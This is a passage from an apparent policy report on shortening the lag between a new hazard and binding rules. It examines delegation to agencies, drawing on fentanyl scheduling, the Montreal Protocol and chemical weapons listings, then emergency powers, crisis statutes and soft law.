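Other evidence suggests that much of the delay in lawmaking protects nothing. The years that the genetic discrimination bill spent blocked in the House did not improve its text or increase anyone's consent to it. Even a step with a clear purpose, such as public comment, may achieve less than its defenders hope. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. But about a third did come with a change, and an agency may have good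 reasons for rejecting a comment, so the finding is a weak argument for abolishing the comment period, though a fair one against treating every comment as valuable.

A government in a hurry should therefore first try to cut the time a draft spends waiting, when nobody is reading, debating or improving it. In the invented example, abolishing a two-month comment period would shorten the AI-assisted rulemaking only from 31.8 months to 29.8, and outsiders would lose their main chance to point out a mistake before the rule took effect.

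## Delegating decisions to expert agencies

Through delegation, a legislature or treaty gives another body the power to make or update binding rules. Before a new hazard exists, a legislature can give an agency the power to control such hazards, and the agency can then use that power without waiting for another statute. The legislature's vote takes as long as any other, but it no longer delays the rule once a hazard appears.

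Suppose the agency in the invented example already has such a power and needs three months to use it, about as long as US drug officials took to ban a whole family of opioids in 2018. If it starts on the day the hazard becomes practicable, the lag is three months, compared with 31.8 months for the AI-assisted rulemaking. With eight new hazards a year, the number without a rule at any time falls from about 21 to two (8 × 0.25 years).

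### What the statute has to settle

The US power to quickly ban new drugs shows what legislators have to decide in advance. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with Schedule I the strictest. To add a drug, officials normally have to get a scientific evaluation from the health department, weigh eight factors, and let the public comment. This typically took six to 12 months, according to O'Connor (1991), in *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, a Supreme Court opinion on the power to ban drugs faster. Drug makers used the delay to sell "designer drugs", which differed slightly from banned ones. In 1984 Congress created a faster way to ban drugs temporarily, which the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) now uses.

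| Choice | What legislators decide | Temporary drug scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Which hazards the agency can act on | Drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use |
| Trigger | What the agency must find first | That a ban is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" |
| Deadline | How soon the agency must act | No date for acting, but 30 days' notice before a ban |
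| Review | Who can check the decision | The health department comments without a veto, and courts mostly have to wait |
| Expiry | When the rule lapses | At first one year plus six months, now two years plus one |

A broad mandate lets an agency cover more unforeseen hazards but gives it and the courts less guidance. Requiring proof of harm before an agency can act prevents needless bans, but the proof may come too late. The DEA, for example, has to consider a drug's "history and current pattern of abuse". A similar test for pathogens might require an outbreak before officials could act.

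### Telling an agency that it must act

Giving an agency a power helps only if the agency uses it. *Handmaidens of the legislature?* (Haeder and Yackee, 2022) examined 348 statutes from 1950 to 1987 that gave new rulemaking powers to the US Department of the Interior, and matched each to the first draft rule that relied on it. Congress said that the department "must" or "shall" issue a rule in 69 of the statutes, and used permissive wording such as "may" in the other 279.

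About half of the mandatory statutes led to a draft rule within a year, while fewer than 20% of the permissive ones had done so after two years. After four years, the shares were about 60% for mandatory statutes and 25% for permissive ones. An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee (2019), which covered several agencies, also found that mandatory wording makes a rule more likely.

The wording may not explain the whole difference, because Congress might write "must" when a problem is urgent or when officials already know what rule they want. Haeder and Yackee controlled for the length of the statute, the number of hearings and the department's workload, and mandatory wording still predicted faster action. But they studied only one department, their data end in 1990, and they measured the time until the draft rule, which can come years before the final rule.

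Legislators can set a deadline for a rule, but agencies regularly miss these deadlines and sometimes never issue the rule at all, according to Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*. *A Race for the Regs* argues that deadlines should work better when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because that party's members want rules finished before they lose power.

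Congress can't order a rule on a hazard that nobody has imagined, so a power meant for new hazards has to leave the agency some discretion. But a statute could require the agency to decide whether to ban a new hazard within 60 days of receiving credible evidence of it, and to publish its reasons either way.

### Fentanyl-related drugs, 2018 to 2025

From 2015 the DEA used its temporary power eight times, on 17 opioids related to the painkiller fentanyl. This didn't work because, as DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) explains, whenever officials banned one drug, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule and sold the new version as legal. Meanwhile, deaths involving synthetic opioids doubled in a year, to 20,145 in the 12 months to January 2017.

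The DEA then banned the whole family. It defined the family by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, so the ban covered thousands of chemicals, including ones that nobody had yet sold. The agency wrote to the health department on 6 November 2017, published its notice on 29 December and put the ban into force on 6 February 2018, 92 days after the letter.

The temporary ban could last three years at most. To make it permanent, the DEA would have needed evidence on the drugs' effects, and for many of them there was none. Congress therefore extended the ban by 15 months on 6 February 2020, the day it would have expired. By mid-2025, Congress had extended it ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). *Comparison of Proposed Legislation Concerning Fentanyl-Related Substances* (Lampe and Sacco, 2023)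 lists the extensions up to the end of 2022, including one of four days in March 2022. Congress put most of these extensions in spending laws.

The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the ban permanent on 16 July 2025, more than seven years after the DEA's order. It kept the 2018 definition of the drugs. Delegation had kept a ban in force while legislators disagreed, mainly about punishment. Lampe and Sacco compare two bills, only one of which exempted the new drugs from mandatory minimum sentences based on quantity. A subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) heard that more than 100 civil rights groups had objected to class-wide scheduling because it would expose more people to such sentences.

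Even without the order, the drugs would not have been entirely legal. A 1986 law treats a close chemical relative of a banned drug as banned if it has similar effects and is meant for human consumption. But prosecutors have to prove the similarity to each new jury, and juries have reached inconsistent results.

It is much less clear whether the ban saved lives. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that more than 93,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2020, a record, although the ban had been in force since 2018. Rising deaths don't prove that the ban failed, because ordinary fentanyl was the larger problem and was already illegal to sell on the street. Courts sentenced 1,918 people for trafficking fentanyl in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, and only three for trafficking drugs covered by the class ban. The ban may have deterred manufacturers from making new variants, or ordinary fentanyl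 may have been profitable enough that they had no need to.

### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

Treaties can also delegate decisions, often to a meeting of their members. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which governments adopted in 1987, has a fast procedure for tightening limits on chemicals it already controls and a slower one for adding new chemicals.

Members make the quick changes, called adjustments, after reviewing scientific assessments. They must receive a proposal at least six months before they vote on it. Under the *Montreal Protocol*, they must seek consensus first, but if that fails they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority. An adjustment binds every member, even one that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the United Nations circulates the decision, and no state has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical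 requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Members used both procedures at their Copenhagen meeting in November 1992. The adjustments took effect for all members on 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment entered into force nine months later, in June 1994, and only for the states that had ratified it by then. The next set of adjustments cited here was slightly faster: members adopted it on 7 December 1995 and most of it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, those adjustments took at least 14 months.

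Members can also use the slow amendment procedure to widen what the fast adjustment procedure covers. Their 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons, gases used for cooling that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. According to the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, the amendment also lets members adjust the official figures for how strongly these gases warm the planet. States had to ratify the amendment but don't have to ratify later adjustments made under it.

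### Listing new nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut for its lists of chemicals. The Novichok nerve agents used in Salisbury in March 2018 came under its monitoring rules 27 months later. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, seven months after the attack, and members took another 13 months to agree. Most of the remaining time was a fixed 180-day wait, which began when the head of the treaty organisation notified governments of the decision.

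Under the treaty, a proposal that the executive council recommends can pass without a vote of the full membership, but a single objection sends it to the annual conference. Russia objected, but according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, it changed its position after other states accepted its own proposal to list different chemicals. The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Chemistry World reported that these were the first additions since the treaty entered into force in 1997, so there is only one case for judging the procedure's speed.

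A treaty change that needs no ratification can still have different effective dates in different countries. The organisation gave 7 June 2020 as the effective date for all members, but the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) lists the changes as in force for Canada on 5 February 2021. An assessor should therefore check when officials in each country began applying a new listing.

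### How much time delegation saved

| Decision | Time under delegated power | Time for new law |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on fentanyl-related drugs | 3 months from letter to ban | Over 7 more years until Congress passed a permanent ban |
| Ozone adjustments of 1995 | 8 months from adoption, at least 14 from proposal | 4.2 years from adoption, on average, for environmental treaties to bind a European state |
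| New nerve agents on the chemical weapons list | 20 months from proposal | Over 10 years to negotiate the original treaty and 4 more to bring it into force |

The comparison makes delegation seem to save somewhat more time than it does. By 2018 almost every government had agreed to ban chemical weapons, and members only had to decide which chemicals to monitor. A new treaty on that narrow question would probably have taken much less than 14 years. Some of the time saved therefore came from the earlier agreement, which delegation only preserved.

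The DEA was fast because one official could decide. The treaty routes were slower because nearly 200 governments had a say and both treaties impose a six-month wait. Governments could agree to a shorter wait for urgent listings.

### Hazards outside the mandate

A delegated power can still miss a hazard that its drafters didn't foresee. The fentanyl definition doesn't cover nitazenes, a different family of opioids, some of which are far stronger than fentanyl. The DEA has gone back to banning these a few at a time. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (DEA, 2025) gave notice on 26 June 2025 of a ban on seven of them, and the DEA issued the order on 15 October, almost four months later. A bill to ban the whole family passed a House committee in July 2026, according to *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

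A definition can also cover too much. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that the class ban on fentanyl-related drugs may include chemicals that have no effect on people. The 2025 statute has no quick way to remove them from the ban. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) describes how a strict ban may discourage crime but make the drugs harder to study.

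The same complaint came up in August 2026, when the DEA went ahead with an emergency ban on SR-17018, an opioid from publicly funded research into safer pain treatment. Jaster (2026) warns in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* that the ban could obstruct that research. Jaster writes for a group that campaigns against strict drug laws, but the concern is reasonable. The 2025 statute partly addresses it. Scientists who already have permission to study Schedule I drugs can keep working on a newly banned one while they apply to add it to their permission, but other scientists have to stop.

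### Lost staff and industry influence

An agency also needs people who can use its powers. Haeder and Yackee found that when Congress allowed a rule but didn't require it, the Interior Department acted sooner if it had more staff, more recent rulemaking experience and less unfinished work. In March 2025 the US health department announced about 10,000 job cuts, including about 3,500 at the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the medical evidence when the DEA wants to ban a drug.

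Those cuts haven't obviously slowed temporary bans. The DEA (2026) filed notice on 1 July 2026 that it would ban three substances related to a compound from the kratom plant. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) put the ban into force on 26 August, eight weeks later. But the DEA is familiar with opioids. Losing a few specialists could matter much more for a hazard that few people in government understand.

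An agency that lacks expertise may come to rely on the industry it regulates. This is one route to what political scientists call capture, in which an agency serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX airliner. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had delegated too much to the company.

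The risk of regulatory capture depends on who profits from the hazard or from the materials and equipment used to make it. No lawful industry sells nerve agents, so few companies would lobby against listing one. Companies that sell DNA or laboratory chemicals would have a large stake in a rule requiring them to check their customers, and much of the technical knowledge needed to write it. The DEA may be biased towards controlling drugs too tightly, because it is a police agency and gains little when research goes well.

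### Courts after Loper Bright

From 1984, American courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. This matters for new hazards because old statutes are often unclear about things legislators never imagined.

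Congress can still delegate decisions to agencies after the ruling. If a statute explicitly gives an agency discretion, courts must respect that discretion as long as the agency stays within the limits Congress set and gives proper reasons.

Courts have since ruled both for and against agencies. In January 2025 a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rule, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. In March, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied a 1968 gun law to kits for assembling firearms at home. The justices decided, without deferring to the agency, that the old wording covered at least some of the kits. In May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, they told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies' factual and policy judgements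 in environmental reviews.

These three cases suggest that Congress should write discretion into a statute explicitly, though three prominent cases can't show how often agencies now lose. An agency is more likely to win in court if the statute expressly lets it list "any biological agent that the agency finds capable of causing a severe epidemic" than if it has to stretch a power over "dangerous germs" to cover a piece of synthetic DNA.

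### Whether delegation weakens democratic control

Some critics think that no agency should have such powers, however carefully Congress writes them. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who had been convicted of making a temporarily banned drug, took this argument to the Supreme Court. Their lawyer said that the law gave the attorney general "unchecked power to adopt and then to enforce criminal prohibitions", according to the transcript of *Daniel Touby v. the United States*.

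All nine justices rejected the argument. O'Connor wrote that Congress had limited the power by specifying what officials must find before they ban a drug. Defendants could also challenge a temporary ban at their own trials. Otherwise, people affected by a ban might wait up to 18 months to contest it in court. She considered that wait acceptable because Congress wanted a quick response. Temporary bans can now last three years, so the wait could be twice as long.

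A court can rule that a power is constitutional without settling whether it is democratic. *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (Haeder and Yackee, 2020) discusses an argument by the law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker about the passage of time. An agency may use a power that Congress granted decades ago, when most of today's members weren't in office and voters had other concerns. Elected politicians can still influence the agency through its budget and the choice of its leaders, but possibly no current member of Congress voted for the power.

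Adler and Walker want Congress to revisit such powers regularly. The fentanyl ban shows that setting an expiry date, the obvious way to make Congress do so, can achieve little. Congress voted to extend the ban ten times, mostly in spending laws that members had to pass for other reasons, so those votes are weak evidence of whether members supported it. If Congress had missed a date, the ban would have lapsed regardless of whether anyone wanted it to.

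Legislators could instead let a rule continue unless they vote it down, as Congress voted down the digital asset tax rule in 2025. This protects the public from an accidental lapse, but it makes a bad rule harder to remove because critics need a majority. The better default depends on which mistake would do more damage. A ban on a drug that might become a medicine should probably lapse unless legislators renew it, but an accidental lapse is the greater danger when the ban covers a nerve agent with no peaceful use.

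The democratic objection is therefore a good reason to limit delegated powers, but a weaker reason to refuse them. Legislators who refuse to delegate keep formal control over every rule, but they may not act in time. Setting limits in advance at least lets them decide what officials may do in a crisis before they are under pressure from one.

### When to delegate

Delegation works best when legislators agree on the aim and leave the agency a technical question, such as whether a new molecule belongs to a dangerous family. Disputes over who gains and who loses are harder to delegate. Members of the World Health Organization, for example, can't agree on how to share vaccines in return for pathogen samples, and they would probably not let its staff decide.

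Heavy criminal penalties also make a delegated power harder to pass and renew, as the fight over fentanyl sentences showed. Legislators could let an agency quickly impose duties such as licensing, record-keeping or customer checks, but keep decisions about prison terms for themselves. The agency also needs enough specialists to judge the evidence, and a way to remove a substance from the list as quickly as it added it.

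All of this depends on passing the statute before the hazard becomes practicable.

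## Using emergency powers and crisis legislation

A government that has not delegated the right power in advance can still make binding rules in weeks or even days. On 20 February 2026 the US president signed an order putting a 10% tariff on most imports, and it took effect four days later. Governments have three main ways to act this fast:

- In a declared emergency, the executive uses special powers that a constitution or statute holds in reserve, such as the power to ban imports or close businesses.
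- A legislature can pass a crisis statute within days or weeks, usually by skipping most of the committee stage.
- An agency can issue a rule without taking public comments first. US agencies mostly rely on the good cause exception, which applies when prior comment is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest.

Only a crisis statute can give the government a power it lacks. A president or an agency has to find a legal basis in existing law, and a court may later decide that there was none.

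### Agency rules without prior comment

In August 2026 GAO reviewed 128 major US rules that agencies had issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first publishing a draft. Major rules are mostly those with an effect of at least $100 million a year, and these 128 made up about 11% of all major rules from that period. Interim final rules, which take effect immediately while the agency collects comments, accounted for 116 of the 128. The other 12 made changes that the agencies expected nobody to oppose.

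Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71%. Most of the rest relied on another exemption, such as one Congress had written into a particular statute. GAO didn't judge whether the agencies' reasons were good.

Agencies used interim final rules much more during the pandemic, issuing 55 in response to COVID-19, compared with two to ten a year outside the pandemic. But the share citing good cause changed little, at 75% for the pandemic rules (41 of 55) and 67% for the others (41 of 61).

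Rules made quickly can come with less analysis. Of the 128 rules, 85 (66%) reported their expected economic effects. Only 33% of the pandemic rules did, compared with 93% of the interim final rules issued before and after the public health emergency. Most of that gap came from one small-business loan programme. It accounted for 30 of the pandemic rules, and none of those reported economic effects. Of the other 25 pandemic rules, 18 did.

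The good cause exception lets an agency skip taking and answering public comments before a rule takes effect, but it doesn't make officials write the rule any faster, and it can't help an agency that has nobody free to write it. The health department published temporary changes to public health insurance on 6 April 2020, 24 days after the president declared a national emergency. The DEA, by contrast, took two years to update its regulations after an opioid statute of October 2018, even though it said comments were unnecessary because the rule merely copied the statute's changes.

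Agencies usually promise to consider comments afterwards. They asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim final rules, up from the 63% that GAO found in 2012. However, 64 of the 116 never led to a later final rule in which the agency could respond. Some of these were probably short-lived pandemic measures that needed no follow-up, but a temporary control on a chemical could stay in force for years with its mistakes uncorrected.

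An agency can use the same exception to remove a control. In April 2025 the president told agencies to use it, where the law allowed, to repeal regulations they considered unlawful. GAO's sample predates those repeals, so its figures may not reflect how agencies use the exception now.

### Three American crisis statutes

Congress normally takes months or years over an important bill, but it passed these three within weeks of the event that prompted them.

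| Statute | Event | Votes in Congress | Signed | Days from event to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | House, 24 October; Senate, 25 October | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Bank rescue | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | House rejects a bill, 29 September; Senate passes a new version, 1 October; House accepts it, 3 October | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
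| CARES Act | President declares a national emergency over COVID-19, 13 March 2020 | Senate, 25 March; House, 27 March | 27 March 2020 | 14 |

The PATRIOT Act mainly expanded the government's surveillance powers. Congress could write it quickly partly because many provisions came from older proposals that members had declined to pass. The act gave recipients of some secret FBI demands for records no clear way to challenge them in court until Congress added one in 2006. In 2015 Congress stopped the government from using the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

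The act's treatment of biological weapons is more relevant to new hazards. A week after the September attacks, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax. Congress responded by making it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. But the act didn't require every laboratory holding dangerous pathogens to register with the government. Congress added that requirement in June 2002, and officials issued an interim rule in December and a final rule in March 2005. The ban took about six weeks, while the full licensing system took more than three years.

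The bank rescue began as a three-page Treasury proposal to spend $700 billion on bad mortgage assets, with a clause that would have kept courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a longer version by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged the same day. Senators then added tax breaks and higher insurance for bank deposits, and dozens of House members changed their votes. Within two weeks of the bill's signing, the Treasury decided to buy shares in banks, and in November it dropped the original plan. Luckily, Congress had written the power broadly enough to allow this. Congress tightened the limits on executive pay in February 2009, but didn't pass a general reform of financial regulation until July 2010.

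The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief. Its small-business loan programme ran out of money 13 days after opening, so Congress added funds in April and loosened the loan terms in June. Congress had told the Small Business Administration to write the programme's rules without waiting for public comments. The agency issued 30 major rules under the CARES Act and a second relief act, so officials worked out much of the programme's design after the vote. In 2023 the agency's inspector general estimated that $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent. Slower checks might have prevented some fraud, but they would also have delayed payments to businesses close to failing.

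All three statutes needed correcting, but so do many statutes that Congress passes slowly, and three famous cases aren't enough to show that haste produces more mistakes. In these cases, Congress moved quickly on money, criminal offences and official powers, and left more technical work for later.

### How governments use declared emergencies

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of those in the world, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) uses these declarations to test what leads governments to declare emergencies. It scores each constitution by the executive's emergency powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. Governments that stood to gain more power were more likely to declare an emergency. How hard the constitution made it to declare one had no clear effect.

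Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved as "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their tables don't support the second claim, because governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose. Both public health and the attraction of extra power seem to have influenced the decision.

Their evidence on misuse is similarly mixed. They recorded 132 incidents in which governments arrested journalists, blocked reporting or restricted the media in other ways. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to do these things than governments that hadn't. Among autocracies, however, 52% of those whose constitutions offered extensive emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those whose constitutions offered few. They found no clear difference among democracies.

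Counting declarations also leaves out governments that can get the same result by decree. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive order. Among democracies with modest emergency powers, 79% of those whose executive had weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41% of those whose executive had strong ones.

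In an earlier study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, after allowing for the number of people affected. The pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the extra deaths, the pattern should have been stronger where governments had declared one, so some other feature of these countries may explain the deaths. Another of their studies found more terrorist attacks in countries under a state of emergency, perhaps because governments declare one when they expect further attacks.

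Other problems may also influence a government's decision to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare one over political turmoil when the economy was in crisis.

The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg are less worried, arguing that legislatures, courts and regional governments did a great deal to restrain national executives during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt reply that the large number of court cases also shows how often executives tried to go too far. Both could be right, but either way, a legislature preparing for a new pathogen has good reason to grant only the powers needed to deal with it. Officials might need to close a laboratory and seize its samples, for example, but not to censor newspapers.

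### Lawmaking in wartime Ukraine

Ukraine has been under martial law since February 2022, but its parliament still takes a long time to pass many bills. *Passage of draft laws during the 14th session* shows an average of 382 days for the 33 bills adopted at second reading in one recent session, including one that took 2,108 days. Without that bill, the average was about 328 days. The median for all 33 was 241 days.

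Parliament was much faster just after the invasion.

| Median days from registration to adoption | Session before the invasion | First six months of war | Next session | Recent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills adopted at first reading | 72 | 8 | 24 | 56 |
| Bills adopted at second reading | 258 | 89.5 | 274 | 241 |

By the session after those six months, bills needing two readings were no longer passing faster than before the war, though bills adopted at first reading were still somewhat faster. Members may have chosen more urgent and less disputed bills in 2022, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the speed-up came from faster work.

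Ukraine's parliament approved an extension of martial law two days after receiving the bill in October 2025, and another after three days in January 2026. A bill on academic integrity, adopted in the same session, took 710 days. An emergency speeds up the measures that politicians connect with it. A proposal on an unfamiliar chemical might move no faster during a war, and could even be delayed.

### American courts and the emergency tariffs

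The most important recent test of emergency powers in the United States concerned tariffs. In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. He could change them almost overnight. In April he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day.

A trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 and an appeals court agreed in August, but the government kept collecting them. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the 1977 act doesn't authorise any tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports, which they found doesn't include taxing them.

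Three of the six justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, said that Congress must speak clearly when it delegates a power this important, even in an emergency statute. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute's words was enough, so the stricter rule for emergency statutes did not have a majority in this case.

The decision leaves much of the 1977 act intact. A president can still block imports and dealings in foreign-owned property to meet a threat that comes mainly from abroad. That power would probably be enough to ban imports of a dangerous new chemical within days. It would be a poor basis for making American laboratories screen their customers, and it might not apply to a pathogen that an American created in the United States.

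On the day of the ruling, the president signed the new 10% tariff under a different law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. It limits such tariffs to 15% and 150 days, so the new one was due to expire on 24 July, as Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) explains. In May, two of the trade court's judges also ruled against this tariff, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting it while the case continued, according to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026).

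The administration had replacement tariffs ready before the 150 days ran out. WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported them on 23 July, the day before the old ones expired. The new tariffs ranged from 10 to 12.5% and were based on Section 301 of the same 1974 act, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

### Hazards that a crisis law reaches too late

Disasters can help legislators act by moving veto players towards agreement, but the damage may have to be very visible first. In 2008, the House rejected the bank rescue bill even though Lehman Brothers had already failed. It passed the bill only after share prices fell sharply and senators added concessions.

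With a crisis statute, the governance lag is the time from when the hazard becomes practicable to the first obvious harm, plus the time needed to pass the law. Suppose somebody uses the hazard in the invented example 24 months after it becomes practicable, and a ban takes effect 45 days later, as fast as Congress passed the PATRIOT Act. The lag is then about 25.5 months, versus 16.8 months for the AI-assisted rule that an agency started early. The crisis statute would take effect sooner only if the harm came within about 15 months of the hazard becoming practicable.

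That delay may be tolerable if the first incident is small and later ones are preventable. For example, after a poison attack that kills three people, a ban and tighter sales controls could still make the next attack harder. The delay is much worse for a pathogen that spreads between people, because the first release might cause the whole disaster. A new law also can't remove people's knowledge of a method that has already been published.

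Governments sometimes act before a hazard causes harm at home. The US health department declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020, when the country had fewer than ten confirmed cases but officials could already see what the virus was doing in China. Congress passed the CARES Act eight weeks later, when the country had about 100,000 confirmed cases. If a hazard appeared everywhere at once, officials would have no earlier outbreak abroad to warn them.

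Crisis laws also suit some kinds of control better than others. A legislature can set a sum of money or a prison term in a line or two. A rule on screening DNA orders has to specify which sequences are dangerous, who checks them, and what a company does with a doubtful customer. Officials can test these choices only with help from experts, and mistakes can stop useful research or make the rule easy to evade. In the anthrax response, the new criminal offense came years before the completed licensing rules.

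A tested draft held in reserve would partly solve this problem, much as older surveillance proposals helped Congress in 2001. AI could help write such drafts and keep them up to date. AI would save little time once a crisis had begun, since the CARES Act took only eight days from introduction to signature. It might be more useful for finding errors in a long bill the night before a vote.

### The record of expiry dates, later votes and court review

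Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend strict time limits on emergencies. They want laws passed during an emergency to lapse when it ends unless parliament passes them again in the normal way. They also favour letting courts review emergency measures afterwards, though they admit that experience with this is mixed.

**Expiry dates** have worked unevenly. The Treasury's power to make new commitments under the bank rescue ended in October 2010, and Congress didn't renew it. By then the crisis had eased and the programme was unpopular. The PATRIOT Act set an expiry date of December 2005 for 16 surveillance provisions. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The deadlines gave critics a chance to win changes, including the end of bulk collection of phone records. The 150-day limit ended the 2026 tariffs imposed under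 Section 122, but importers immediately faced new ones under Section 301. The limit still had some effect, because Section 301 requires an investigation and published findings, which Section 122 does not.

An expiry date limits emergency powers least when the person holding them can also renew them. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents routinely do. In a part of the tariff opinion that only two other justices joined, Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the 1977 act are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Ukraine's president, by contrast, needs parliament's approval for each extension of martial law. Parliament approves extensions within days, which may show weak scrutiny or broad agreement that the war isn't over.

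**Later votes** let legislators end an emergency early, but in the United States the president can veto them. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023, with the president's signature, but by then the separate public health emergency had only a month left. A rule that emergency measures expire after, say, 60 days unless the legislature approves them would be a much stronger check, because the president can't veto a failure to approve.

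**Court review** has stopped some serious overreach, but the time it took has ranged from weeks to years. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked an emergency rule requiring vaccination or testing at large employers, about ten weeks after the workplace safety agency issued it. The tariffs of 2025 lasted about a year. The bulk collection of phone records lasted nine years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the PATRIOT Act didn't authorise it. The delay was largely because the programme was secret for most of that time.

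A late ruling can leave a lot of damage to repair. By August 2026 the customs service had processed $100 billion in tariff refunds, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). The government was still resisting an order to pay back every importer, including companies that hadn't sued. Money is easy to return, but a laboratory that destroyed its samples under an unlawful order couldn't get them back, so a court would need to hear that kind of challenge within days.

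Judges can also stop an excessive measure much more easily than they can supply a missing one. The legal scholars David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele call a failure to act "executive underreach", and point to the Brazilian and American presidents' weak responses to COVID-19. If a president ignores a new hazard, expiry dates on emergency powers and lawsuits won't protect anyone from it. The legislature would have to order officials to act.

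## Using soft law, technical standards and private rules

Scientists, companies and professional bodies can write their own rules without waiting for a legislature or a president. Most of these rules are soft law, which no government directly enforces. Governments also write soft law when they publish guidance instead of a regulation.

A code of conduct sets out how people should behave, often in general terms. A technical standard is detailed enough for somebody to check a product or procedure against it, and usually comes from a committee of experts. A private rule is a condition that a company, funder, journal or insurer sets for anyone who deals with it. For example, some DNA companies screen their orders under private rules, and the new encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers are specified in technical standards.

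Soft law can reduce the danger during the governance lag if the right people follow it, but it doesn't end the lag because it isn't binding.

### What makes people comply

People tend to follow soft law when somebody other than a regulator can make it costly to ignore.

| Pressure | How it works | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Customers, staff and journalists notice broken promises | Companies that few people have heard of |
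| Purchasing rules | A large buyer accepts only suppliers that meet a standard | Sellers with other customers |
| Funding conditions | A funder stops paying researchers who break the rules | Laboratories with their own money |
| Publication | Journals reject work that didn't follow the rules | People who don't want to publish |
| Insurance | An insurer refuses cover | Anyone willing to go uninsured |
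| Liability | A court uses the industry's standard to judge whether a company was careless | People who can't pay or whom nobody can trace |
| Adoption into law | A statute rewards following the standard, or later requires it | People outside the country |

In Marchant's example of stem cell research, top journals publish a paper only if the scientists show that they followed agreed research standards, and scientists need to publish. *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) similarly argues that soft-law standards can help organisations buy AI systems responsibly. A buyer can also make a standard binding on the seller by writing it into the contract.

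These pressures work on people with something to lose. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent doesn't need a journal, a research grant or a good reputation. Soft law can hinder such a person mainly through the companies that sell materials and equipment, which have to consider customers, insurers and possible lawsuits.

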